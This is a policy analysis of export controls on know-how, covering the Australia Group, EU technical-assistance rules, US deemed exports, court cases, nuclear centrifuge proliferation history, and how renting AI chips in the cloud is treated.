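The Australia Group works through licensing, which can stop a transfer before it happens. It is an informal network with no treaty of its own, and each member government decides for itself whether to approve an export.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) mostly covers hardware, such as corrosion-resistant reaction vessels, valves and pumps. It also covers technology "directly associated with" the listed equipment, chemical warfare agents or controlled precursors. Its definition of technology is much the same as in the nuclear rules and expressly includes oral help, so advice given by telephone can be a controlled transfer.

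The controls exclude much of what a chemist learns from books. They do not apply to information in the public domain, basic scientific research or the minimum information needed for a patent application. Approval for equipment also covers the minimum technology that the same customer needs to install, run and repair it. The controls therefore apply mainly to unpublished engineering detail about particular equipment and processes, which is roughly what Imhausen sold.

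The software controls are much narrower. They apply only where an entry mentions software, and in the March 2026 list the only such entry is for toxic gas monitors. The list does not include programs for running a chemical reactor, like the one prosecutors looked for in the Rabta control system.

In a press release from their June 2002 meeting, *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, members of the Australia Group announced that they would control the intangible transfer of information and knowledge "for the first time". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* says that the United States had proposed the common approach.

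The guidelines that members adopted at the same meeting, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Australia Group Agrees New CBW Export Control Measures, June 6* (2002), refer only to "transfers" of equipment, materials and technology and do not use the word "intangible". A government could read "transfers" to include an email or a lecture, but the guidelines did not require that reading. By the time of the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), members had changed the wording to "tangible and intangible transfers" and added software.

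The 2002 guidelines also contained a catch-all, which controls unlisted items based on their end use. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that no other multilateral regime had done this before. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. If the exporter is itself aware of such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Because the guidelines cover technology as well as goods, the catch-all can presumably extend to unlisted know-how.

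In the 2002 guidelines, the catch-all was in a separate part that applied only to members. In the 2015 version, it is in the main guidelines, which the Group encourages all countries to follow.

The control list still has a gap when people travel. It defines an export as a shipment or transmission of controlled items out of the country. An engineer who is already in Libya and works out a solution there does not obviously transmit anything out of Germany. The list's technology controls apply only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so how far a government can control that work depends on its own law.

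In 2010 the Australia Group said preventing intangible transfers was still a priority, and it wanted industry and universities to help. Members were still discussing controls on these transfers in June 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024).

### The European rule on technical assistance

In June 2000, EU governments adopted Joint Action 2000/401/CFSP, which required every member state to control technical assistance that people or firms established in the EU provided outside the EU if it was meant for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or for missiles to carry them. Each state could choose between a ban and a licence requirement. Public information and basic scientific research were exempt.

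Article 8 of Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's current law on dual-use exports, applies directly in all member states. It covers technical assistance sent from the EU to another country, given by an EU resident while abroad, or given inside the EU to a visitor who lives outside it. The last case resembles an American deemed export, although the EU rule depends on where the visitor lives, not on citizenship. The United States has its own controls on support that Americans give to weapons programmes.

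A provider needs a licence under Article 8 if the help relates to an item on the EU's control list and the authorities have informed the provider that the item is or may be intended for one of three uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported without permission.

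A provider who knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the rule to unlisted items and to providers who only have grounds to suspect such a use.

Article 8 exempts help given in a short list of trusted countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, or to their residents. It also exempts public information, basic scientific research, and the minimum help needed to install, run or repair an item that already has an export licence. The other exemptions cover official tasks of member states' authorities and armed forces, and certain missile and space cooperation.

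Suppose an engineer from a German firm went to Libya today to start up a plant with listed reaction vessels. If he knew that the plant would make nerve agent, he would have to notify the authorities, and helping would be a crime under German law. If he believed that it made medicines, and no official had told him otherwise, Article 8 would not require him to do anything. The rules are much stricter about drawings. If his firm emailed controlled plans for the vessels to Hong Kong, it would be exporting listed technology and would need a licence, whatever it believed about the customer.

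The regulation also covers such plans when they are stored in the cloud. Its definition of an export includes making controlled software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU, so a firm that gives a customer in Hong Kong access to a folder of controlled drawings is exporting them. The definition does not mention the use of a processor. A lawyer might argue that renting one out is a "technical service", a phrase in the regulation's definition of technical assistance. Even then, Article 8 would apply only if the assistance related to a listed item intended for one of the three uses, and renting out chips to train a commercial AI model would normally involve none of them.

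## What is a deemed export, and how well has the rule been enforced?

Under the deemed export rule, 15 CFR 734.13, BIS may require a licence for sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. If so, the employer must get the licence before sharing the technology. The rule is older and broader than its EU counterpart, which covers help given to visitors.

The statute behind the rule was originally narrower. According to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Export Administration Act of 1979 covered transfers within the United States to affiliates of controlled countries and to people who knew or intended that the technology would go on to someone unauthorised. In 1994 the Commerce Department dropped intent from its regulations and made nationality the test. Officials no longer had to show that anyone planned to pass the technology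 on, but the rule now also covered many people who had no such plan.

### What counts as a release

There may be a release if a foreign visitor sees the parts inside a cabinet and learns how to build them, but not if the visitor only walks past the closed cabinet. BIS also requires authorisation for someone who uses "access information", such as a password, to cause a release, even to themselves.

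The rule covers source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A foreign employee at an American company can therefore run a controlled program without a deemed export, but may need a licence to read its source code. Because the rule controls what a person learns, it does not cover someone who only uses a chip by renting it.

The old definition included a third kind of release, which came closer to covering tacit knowledge. This was the application of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" to situations abroad (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). Under that wording, an engineer who went home and did the work had released technology, even if he explained nothing to anyone. BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016, and the current one no longer includes this kind of release.

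### A Chinese engineer at an American chip designer

Suppose an engineer with Chinese citizenship takes a job at a chip designer in California on an H-1B, the temporary visa for specialised work. The company first checks whether the rule applies to her. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it does not apply to US permanent residents or naturalised citizens. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so if she had become a permanent resident of Canada before moving to California, the company would treat her as Canadian and would rarely need a licence.

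American arms regulations are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that they count every country where a person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. This approach is closer to Part 810's.

The company then works out which technology she will see and checks whether it could send that technology to China without a licence. But BIS excluded deemed exports from the licence requirements it introduced in October 2022 for advanced computing and chipmaking technology. Companies could therefore share that technology with Chinese nationals in the United States without a licence, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). In 2024, the engineer could have helped design an AI chip that her employer needed a licence to ship to Shanghai.

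She may still need a licence for technology that BIS controls on other grounds. The employer's application identifies the technology and includes her CV, visa type and list of publications. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may all review it. Commerce officials told GAO they also considered signs that the person would stay in the United States, such as family there or a stated plan to apply for permanent residency. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* puts the average processing time for all export licences at 62 days in 2025.

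Approval usually comes with conditions. In 2002, the standard conditions barred foreign employees from using high-performance computers without monitoring, helping to design computers above a set performance level, and seeing technical data on advanced microprocessors. The employer also had to write a security plan and record whether the employee left before becoming a permanent resident. A licence generally lasted two years.

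### Research meant for publication

Most university science falls outside the rule under a policy President Reagan issued in 1985, National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to control them should classify them. It should decide this before the work starts, so that researchers know which rules apply.

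The EAR exclude published information. They also exclude the results of fundamental research if the researchers have not accepted commercial or security restrictions on publishing them. GAO gives the example of a Chinese graduate student whose university needs no licence for research that will appear in a journal. A company that hired the same student for proprietary research into a new product could not rely on that exclusion.

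But the exclusion for research covers its results, not all the information used to produce them. If a student needs a confidential manual for a controlled instrument, the manual is still controlled even if the experiment is publishable.

This led to a long argument about the word "use". GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) describes Commerce's position that "use" technology means the information needed to install, operate, maintain, repair, overhaul and refurbish an item, with all six required together. Information for operating it did not qualify on its own. Officials wanted foreign researchers to be able to run equipment without learning enough to copy it. Part 810, by contrast, covers even advice on repairing one reactor component.

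Commerce's inspector general asked for a change to the definition in March 2004, partly because people who train a student to operate a machine often pass on controlled information. Companies and universities objected when Commerce sought comments. In May 2006 the department kept its definition and restated that all six activities were necessary. Even its own staff remained unsure. On Commerce's guidance, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 deemed export licences. Commerce processed the applications over 17 months, then told the agency that it no longer needed to apply.

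### What the auditors counted

For its 2002 audit, GAO analysed Commerce's licensing database and immigration records for fiscal year 2001. It also interviewed 11 firms with deemed export licences, 15 firms that employed foreign nationals without one, and agents from all eight of Commerce's enforcement field offices. Commerce had approved 822 applications and rejected 3.

Because so few applications were rejected, the protection came mainly from the conditions on the licences. Defense Department officials said they would recommend rejecting many applications without these conditions, but the Commerce Department, which was supposed to monitor compliance, rarely sent field staff to visit firms. Officials said that inspectors could not tell whether the features on a chip were smaller than a licence allowed, or check what colleagues said to one another.

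Commerce disputed this, saying that it visited selected firms and checked whether firms had submitted their security plans. GAO found no evidence that Commerce had visited firms to verify compliance with deemed export conditions. Commerce started a monitoring programme in fiscal year 2006 but dropped it after 2007, citing budget constraints and other priorities.

The inspector general warned in the title of the 2004 report that the rule might not keep sensitive technology from foreign nationals, according to NAFSA, an association for international education. Besides the change to "use", the inspector general recommended considering a person's country of birth, so that a new passport or residence permit would not change whether a license was needed. Commerce adopted neither recommendation and appointed a Deemed Export Advisory Committee to review the whole policy.

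In 2007 the committee concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose well. It proposed protecting a shorter list of technologies more strongly and simplifying the treatment of companies and universities that could show good internal controls, but BIS kept the basic rule.

The two GAO audits give a breakdown by country and technology, although the second withheld the countries' names.

| | Fiscal year 2001 | Fiscal years 2004 to 2009 |
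|---|---|---|
| Largest nationality | China, 73% of licences | One unnamed country, 55% of people covered |
| Electronics | 46% | 25% |
| Telecommunications and information security | 24% | 26% |
| Computers | 20% | 32% |
| Overseas visa applications screened by Commerce | About 54,000 | 150 (2009 only) |
| Cases referred to field offices | 160 | 1 (2009 only) |

Commerce said screening fell because it had moved towards following leads and intelligence. It said this produced better investigations, but gave GAO no documents to support that claim.

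GAO also found that between 2004 and 2009 the United States approved about 1.05 million H-1B visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern, while deemed export licences covered 3,178 people from the same countries. That is about one person for every 330 visas. Many visa holders never see controlled technology and others qualify for a licence exception, so this ratio does not measure how many employers broke the rule.

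The ratio of people under licence to visas varied so much between countries that the average is of little use. One country accounted for 818,000 of the visas but only 444 of the people under licence, or about one person per 1,840 visas. Another, with 149,000 visas, had one per 68. The first was presumably India, whose citizens could receive some controlled technology under a licence exception.

Commerce replied that 0.3 per cent was about right, because roughly the same share of ordinary exports needed a licence. GAO saw no reason why the two shares should match, and none is obvious. GAO recommended that Commerce find out how many of the visa holders should have been covered by a licence, and Commerce agreed. Without that number, neither agency could say how widely employers complied.

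Over the same six years, only 16 investigations ended in penalties, three of them in criminal cases. Commerce fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million, and the largest fine was $560,000. Enforcement officials said that many small and medium-sized firms, particularly in biotechnology, did not know the rule existed.

More recent official figures often combine deemed exports with other licences. In 2022, BIS and its partner agencies denied or returned about 26 per cent of all China applications, including those for deemed exports, according to UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (2023). The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General later checked 76 of the 17,801 China applications that BIS had approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found none approved contrary to the rules. This is good evidence of how officials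 handle applications, but it doesn't measure how often employers fail to apply.

### United States v. Roth

The best-known conviction for sharing research with foreign students came under the arms regulations. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, studied plasma, or electrically charged gas. He worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of military drones with plasma devices on their wings. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to controlled data from the project, and took project documents on a trip to China in 2006.

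The university setting did not help him, because the Air Force contract restricted the release of the data and the work was not fundamental research. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009.

The law punishes only wilful violations, and Roth argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data were on the list of controlled military items. In 2011 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit disagreed, ruling that to show wilfulness prosecutors had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

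They could do so because the university's export control officer had told him that the project was subject to the regulations and that he should not take the data to China. Without such a warning, a jury might well have believed he had made an honest mistake, and a professor at a university with no export control officer may never receive a warning. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, which makes fines much easier to obtain than convictions.

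### The cost in researchers

Employers object that licensing drives away people American industry needs. The advisory committee reported in 2007 that 65 per cent of American manufacturers were short of qualified staff, especially engineers and scientists. When BIS asked for comments on its 2022 exclusion for advanced chips, most respondents supported it, saying that a licence requirement would interfere with recruitment and force companies to take experienced employees off their work. BIS and the other agencies had already decided that the security benefit of foreign talent outweighed the risk that some Chinese employees would pass technology on.

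The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did not contest that decision, but replied that sending the technology to China without authorisation remained illegal and that BIS had no programme to assess whether companies' internal controls prevented it. BIS argued that companies protect their secrets because losing them could ruin the business. That is plausible for a large chip designer, but Commerce enforcement officials had told GAO years earlier that many smaller employers had no means of protecting sensitive technology. The inspector general recommended a plan to reduce the risk, and in August 2024 BIS agreed and promised more outreach to companies.

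The 2001 figures partly support the employers, since officials reviewed 825 applications and rejected only three. But firms may not have applied for people they expected officials to refuse, so the figures cannot show how many people the rule kept out.

Britain makes the check earlier, before a student gets a visa. Since 2007, its Academic Technology Approval Scheme has required many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to obtain a certificate first. The government extended the scheme to researchers in 2021, and exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other countries. Officials assess the person and the proposed research once, so a professor does not have to seek permission for each document. But officials cannot easily anticipate what a student will come across in the laboratory two years later.

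Japan changed its test for deemed exports in May 2022. Before then, a foreigner who had worked in Japan or lived there for six months generally counted as a resident, and sharing technology with residents needed no licence. The government then clarified that a licence may be needed if a resident, including a Japanese citizen, is under strong foreign influence, for example because they work for a foreign government or get a large share of their income from one. Foreign influence seems a better guide than nationality to who might pass technology on, but universities have to rely largely on staff to disclose who pays them.

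### The hydrogen bomb article

Export controls no longer apply to information once it is public, so a government that considers an article dangerous has to act before it is published. In March 1979 the American government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who works it out.

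The magazine argued that Morland had used only unclassified sources and interviews, and that the First Amendment protects the press from censorship before publication. It also said that the public needed to understand the weapons to debate them. The government replied that assembling scattered facts into a correct design could help another country build the bomb sooner, even if each fact was public.

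Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He doubted that the article gave complete instructions, but thought that wrongly allowing publication could do far more harm than wrongly delaying it. While the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case in September, and the article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

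### The flu paper

The Dutch government tried to use an export licence instead of an injunction to control the publication of research. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. He wanted to publish his methods in the American journal *Science*. An American advisory board first recommended withholding the details, then reversed that advice in March 2012 after seeing a revised version.

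The Dutch authorities said that sending the manuscript to the journal would count as exporting controlled technology from the EU. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received it in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. The American EAR, by contrast, exclude manuscripts sent to journal editors for publication.

Erasmus went to court, arguing that the paper had never needed an export licence because it was basic scientific research, which EU law exempts. It also argued that requiring a licence for a scientific article amounted to censorship. The government argued that the exemption had to be narrow because the methods might help someone make a biological weapon. A Dutch district court sided with the government in 2013, finding that the work had a practical aim and that the paper went beyond what was already public.

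In July 2015 an appeals court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds. The court did not decide whether Fouchier had needed the licence, because he had already received it. By then his methods had been in print for three years.

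## Did controls on know-how slow weapons programmes?

A prison sentence for passing on know-how does not show that the weapons programme receiving it slowed down. Testing that would mean comparing programmes that were subject to a strict law with similar programmes that were not. This is hard to do because a refused licence leaves no record of what the customer would have built. Researchers have therefore relied on detailed histories of a few programmes and on statistical studies of whether countries with foreign help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The best of the histories are about gas centrifuges.

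### An early attempt at secrecy

In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped the Soviet Union develop a simple, reliable centrifuge. He reproduced the work at the University of Virginia, largely from memory. A team of no more than 15 people at Union Carbide then took up the design and mastered it within 15 months, according to an account by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, cited by the National Security Archive.

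The commission concluded that other countries could do the same. In 1960 its chairman and the Secretary of State tried to persuade Western European allies to put their centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. West German and Dutch work was still unclassified, and Brazil had already bought some machines. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, the commission's staff thought secrecy could limit only the spread of the latest advances, so they also wanted safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

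### What Khan took, and what Pakistan still needed

The Dutch government classified its centrifuge work, but A. Q. Khan still gained access to it. In 1972 he joined a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He saw centrifuge designs there, including German ones that he helped translate, and learned which firms supplied the parts. He took designs and supplier contacts when he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975.

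The contacts may have mattered as much as the designs, because Pakistan could not make many of the parts itself. Khan later told an Egyptian newspaper that his programme bought mainly through front companies abroad, which added 15 to 25 per cent to the price (Albright 2001, *Preventing Illegal Exports*). A German supplier was still sending unfinished centrifuge components to Khan's laboratory in 1993, according to a court case described in *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* (exportcontrols.info).

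Pakistan also needed teachers. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig writes that China supplied enrichment technology in the early 1980s, that its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working, and that it also provided highly enriched uranium and a weapon design. He dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990, 15 years after Khan's return, but Pakistan also spent those years designing and funding the bomb, so they do not measure how long it took to learn about centrifuges.

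In 1983 a Dutch court tried Khan in his absence and convicted him of attempted espionage over letters asking former colleagues for more information. An appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

By then Pakistan had its own know-how to sell. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to three more countries. The starting dates below come from Kroenig.

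| Buyer | Pakistani help began | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 | Announced its first enriched uranium from linked centrifuges in 2006 |
| Libya | 1997 | Gave up its programme in 2003 without a working plant |
| North Korea | 1997 | Showed an enrichment plant to visiting American scientists in 2010 |

Iran and Libya bought from the same network, with very different results, so access to designs cannot have been the only thing that set the pace. (North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so it is not evidence of what the centrifuge sales achieved.)

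### The German specialists in Iraq

Iraq's programme is much better documented. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council forced Iraq to dismantle it, and IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's account of its purchases against suppliers' records. Albright wrote in 2001 that no other country had described its secret buying in such detail.

Iraq started in 1987 with an old, unclassified American centrifuge design. By early 1988 its engineers were having trouble making the parts and running test centrifuges. They turned to H+H Metalform, a small German machine-tool company that Iraq half owned. H+H put them in touch with Walter Busse and Bruno Stemmler, two specialists from MAN, a German company that had developed centrifuges for Urenco. Busse knew how to make rotors, the centrifuge's spinning tubes, and Stemmler had run MAN's first test laboratory.

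exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a history based on trial evidence and interviews, describes what they passed on. In August 1988 Stemmler flew to Baghdad with a stack of documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick, some of them classified. When H+H's co-owner asked him whether this was dangerous, he replied that "I can do with my know-how what I want to do".

The Iraqis valued the drawings most. They also questioned Stemmler at length, often without his colleagues in the room, and said that even his wrong answers helped them analyse their problems. Their earlier struggles had helped prepare them, since senior Iraqis said that without that experience the new designs "might have looked strange". By February 1989 they had drawn up four designs of their own.

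The Iraqi engineers then got stuck on the rotors. H+H had agreed to supply about 50 made of a special steel but could not meet the specification, even with Busse advising. MAN had once found such tubes so hard to make that it kept its first acceptable one as a prized object. In the summer of 1989 Iraq began parallel work on carbon-fibre rotors with Karl Heinz Schaab, another former MAN employee. Stemmler said of one surface treatment that it "takes a long time to develop a feeling for the process", and he expected to spend months in Iraq experimenting alongside the engineers. He hoped for a well-paid post in Baghdad, so he had a reason to stress how much Iraq still needed him, but the trouble with the rotors suggests that he was right.

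Iraq tested single machines for many months in 1990. When the bombing began in January 1991, almost two and a half years after Stemmler's first delivery, Iraq's centrifuges had produced no significant amount of enriched uranium. Inspectors believed the team was close to being able to build and run a centrifuge with confidence. According to the history, Iraq would probably have had plants by the mid-1990s that could make enough material for several weapons a year if it had not invaded Kuwait.

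If so, the specialists saved Iraq a lot of time. A lawyer who defended Schaab and H+H's co-owner also wrote, in the Institute for Science and International Security's *German companies deliveries to areas of tension*, that the know-how his clients' companies supplied let Iraq save on research and development. According to exportcontrols.info, the Munich court that sentenced Schaab in 1999 considered the documents he had sold valuable to Iraq, but not enough on their own to develop and make a centrifuge.

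German law did little to interrupt this work. Some MAN employees knew by September 1988 that Stemmler and Busse were helping an Arab country. According to exportcontrols.info, police questioned the two men and H+H's co-owner in July 1989, apparently mainly about export applications, but released them the same day, and the help continued. As in the Rabta case, prosecutors first won a conviction over goods, when a court found Schaab guilty in 1993 of illegally exporting rotors. They charged him with treason over the know-how only in 1999, after Iraq had disclosed how much he had done.

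### Does foreign help raise the odds of a bomb?

Pakistan and Iraq may be unusual, so Kroenig looked for a general pattern. He covered 156 countries from 1945 to 2000, with one record per country per year, or 5,901 in all. He counted a country as helped once another state had given it "sensitive" assistance in one of these forms:

- help with designing and building a weapon;
- a significant quantity of weapons-grade material;
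- help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

He measured whether a country got its first weapon, not whether it started a programme. He used a hazard model, which estimates how much a given factor changes the chance that a country without a weapon gets one in a given year.

Sensitive assistance raised that chance about eightfold, an increase of 711 per cent, with wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and several other factors held constant. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent.

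These figures rest on very few events. Nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of about 2 to 28 times. He reports that the result held when he removed each of the three countries, presumably one at a time, because removing all three would leave no recipient in the data with a weapon.

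Selection is a more serious worry. A government that badly wants a bomb will look harder for a supplier, and may succeed because of its determination rather than the help. When Kroenig matched the records of helped countries with the most similar records of unhelped ones, the estimated increase grew to more than 1,200 per cent. But matching can only account for recorded differences, and determination is hard to record. The smallest estimate, for countries with active programmes, is more informative because all of those governments wanted a weapon.

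*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) made a broader claim about civilian nuclear cooperation. Using more than 2,000 agreements between countries, Fuhrmann found that even training scientists or supplying research reactors made a state more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and to acquire them. His measure is closer to know-how than Kroenig's, which leaves out scientific exchanges. It is also more prone to selection bias, because a government considering a weapon has good reason to seek civilian training first.

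Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) debated the article with Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in *International Security*, where the article had also appeared. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepted that civilian programmes give a country more technical capacity, but argued that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

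Kroenig counts only help from states, so his data are a poor guide to leaks like those Khan and the Germans caused. His list records French and Chinese help to Pakistan but not the Dutch designs, and Italian help to Iraq from 1976 but not the German specialists.

### Can engineers rediscover what others know?

Export controls on know-how rest on the assumption that a country will have trouble developing it alone. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) supports this assumption by arguing that nuclear weapons design depends on skills that people pass on in person. The argument draws on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers.

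The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, according to an article in The Independent. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

The argument also implies that the skills can be lost. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in a qualified sense. A later generation could read the documents but would have to reinvent part of the work. On this view, governments should worry less about stolen drawings than about experienced engineers who go to work for the buyer.

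In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that this protection has largely gone, at least for enrichment. He says nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in about 20 countries and on once-secret American and British studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks running a research programme is still difficult, and that poor institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

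The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote about designing weapons and Kemp about making the uranium for them. Where they overlap, the cases are mixed. Iraq's first year fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's position, since Iraqi engineers had a published design but could not get it to work well. But Iraq then switched to a much more demanding machine, possibly encouraged by people who hoped to sell it the tools, so it never tested whether patient work on a basic model would have been enough.

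Kemp's examples are less helpful than one would expect from their number. The Union Carbide team worked fast, but it could draw on Zippe's results and American industry. The countries that developed centrifuges independently include Italy and Sweden, whose success is weak evidence of what Libya could have done. His point about institutions is plausible, but it makes his main claim hard to refute, because one can blame almost any failure on bad management.

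Albright disagrees with Kemp, arguing that few countries seeking nuclear weapons have managed without foreign help. His evidence has its own bias, because a country that bought nothing abroad would have left investigators much less to find.

### Stopping, delaying and exposing a programme

Controls did not stop Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, and in Iraq a war ended the programme. Controls may have prevented programmes that nobody heard about, since a government that cannot find anyone to teach it may never start. Kroenig suggests that Egypt failed because it could not find a supplier, although his table lists French help to Egypt with reprocessing from 1980.

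There is better evidence for delay. Iraq got around some obstacles easily. When its engineers could not get German visas, they met the specialists in Austria instead. Other obstacles were harder to overcome. Schaab says that the Iraqis stopped asking him for a machine to wind carbon fibre after he told them he would need an end-user certificate. A Swiss company agreed to supply a winding machine, but international sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait kept it from reaching Iraq.

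Secrecy also took time. Iraq hired the German firm Interatom to construct a building for centrifuge work without telling the firm its purpose. The design took months, partly because the Iraqis had to keep their centrifuge engineers away from the contractor, and construction was far behind schedule by October 1990. In 1989, 22 members of the programme took a course at Interatom and had to disguise what they wanted to learn. These delays seem to have lasted months rather than decades, and the need for secrecy came from controls on goods as well as know-how.

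Controls can also expose a programme, but controls on know-how do so only if someone reports what they hear. According to Schaab, MAN alerted the authorities after Stemmler approached one of its employees. The police visit that followed did not lead the authorities to Iraq's main centrifuge site, which inspectors discovered only after the war. Officials could do more about physical shipments. In October 2003 they diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, two months before Libya announced that it was giving up its programme.

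None of this measures what a licensing law achieves. The effect of such a law can be written roughly as:

Change in the chance of a weapon = change the law makes in the chance of foreign help × change that help makes in the chance of a weapon

Kroenig and Fuhrmann estimated only the second factor. The first must often have been close to zero, because in many of Kroenig's cases the supplier was itself a government. France built Israel's reactor and reprocessing plant, so a French licensing office would not have refused permission. Licensing matters more for private sellers like Stemmler. One could compare what German specialists did before and after the 1990 reforms, but the embargo on Iraq began in August of that year, so the effects of the reforms and the embargo would be hard to separate.

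## Why did renting a chip not count as exporting it?

A data centre that rents out AI chips doesn't give its customers drawings like those Stemmler took to Baghdad, and for years that was enough to keep the rental outside American export controls. The Remote Access Rule made a large exception for AI chips, but BIS otherwise kept its general position on cloud computing.

### A rental from contract to download

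Suppose the Shanghai company described earlier rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for 30 days. The data centre keeps the chips throughout the rental.

The contract sets the number of chips, the period and the price. The data centre opens an account and sends the customer's engineers a password or digital key. From Shanghai, the engineers upload their data and training program and start the job. The chips run the program over the data many times, adjusting the model's weights a little at each step. Meanwhile, the data centre's staff supply power and cooling and replace machines that fail. When training ends, the engineers download the weights, and the data centre rents the same chips to somebody else.

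The table shows how the definitions in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* and BIS's advice on cloud computing applied to each step before November 2026.

| Step | What moves | An export or reexport, if the chips are in Malaysia? | An export, if the chips are in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Money | No | No |
| Login | A password or key | No, unless it opens controlled technology or software | No, with the same exception |
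| Upload | The customer's data and program | Normally not, if both are the customer's own work | No, because the files are coming in |
| Training | Nothing | No, because the data centre is providing a service | No, for the same reason |
| Download | The model's weights | Normally not | Possibly, but only a controlled file needs a licence |

The two downloads differ because the EAR cover items located in the United States, whoever owns them. A file that a Chinese company makes in Malaysia with its own program normally has no such connection to the United States.

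The AI Diffusion Rule created a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It treated weights as the product of a plant, and a data centre with controlled American chips could count as that plant, so on paper, weights trained in Malaysia could come under American controls wherever they were sent next. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this control ended with the rest of the rule in November 2026.

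### The 2009 opinion

BIS gave its position in an advisory opinion, a letter telling a company how the rules apply to the facts it has described. An unnamed company had asked in October 2008 about cloud computing and grid computing, which spreads a customer's work over a loose group of machines. The company said it could not see which application a customer was running.

BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

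The exemption covered only computing capacity. If the provider sent the customer controlled software, it was exporting. Unpublished manuals, instructions and consulting on how to use the system also came under the EAR, although they did not always need a licence. A data centre could therefore rent out a very powerful computer without an export licence, but it had to check whether it needed one before sending an engineer to explain how to use the computer.

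BIS also decided that the provider is not the exporter of the customer's results, because the customer gets the main benefit from sending them abroad. But the EAR define an exporter as someone in the United States, and BIS acknowledged that a customer abroad could not be the exporter either. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that BIS's approach put the burden of compliance on users rather than providers. If the customer was foreign and the results were controlled, it was unclear who was supposed to apply for a licence.

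### An older rule on remote access

American rules already restricted some remote use. A licence exception for fast computers, named after the Adjusted Peak Performance measure, let companies ship the machines to many countries without a licence. One condition was that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access them "either physically or computationally", which covered people who logged in from elsewhere.

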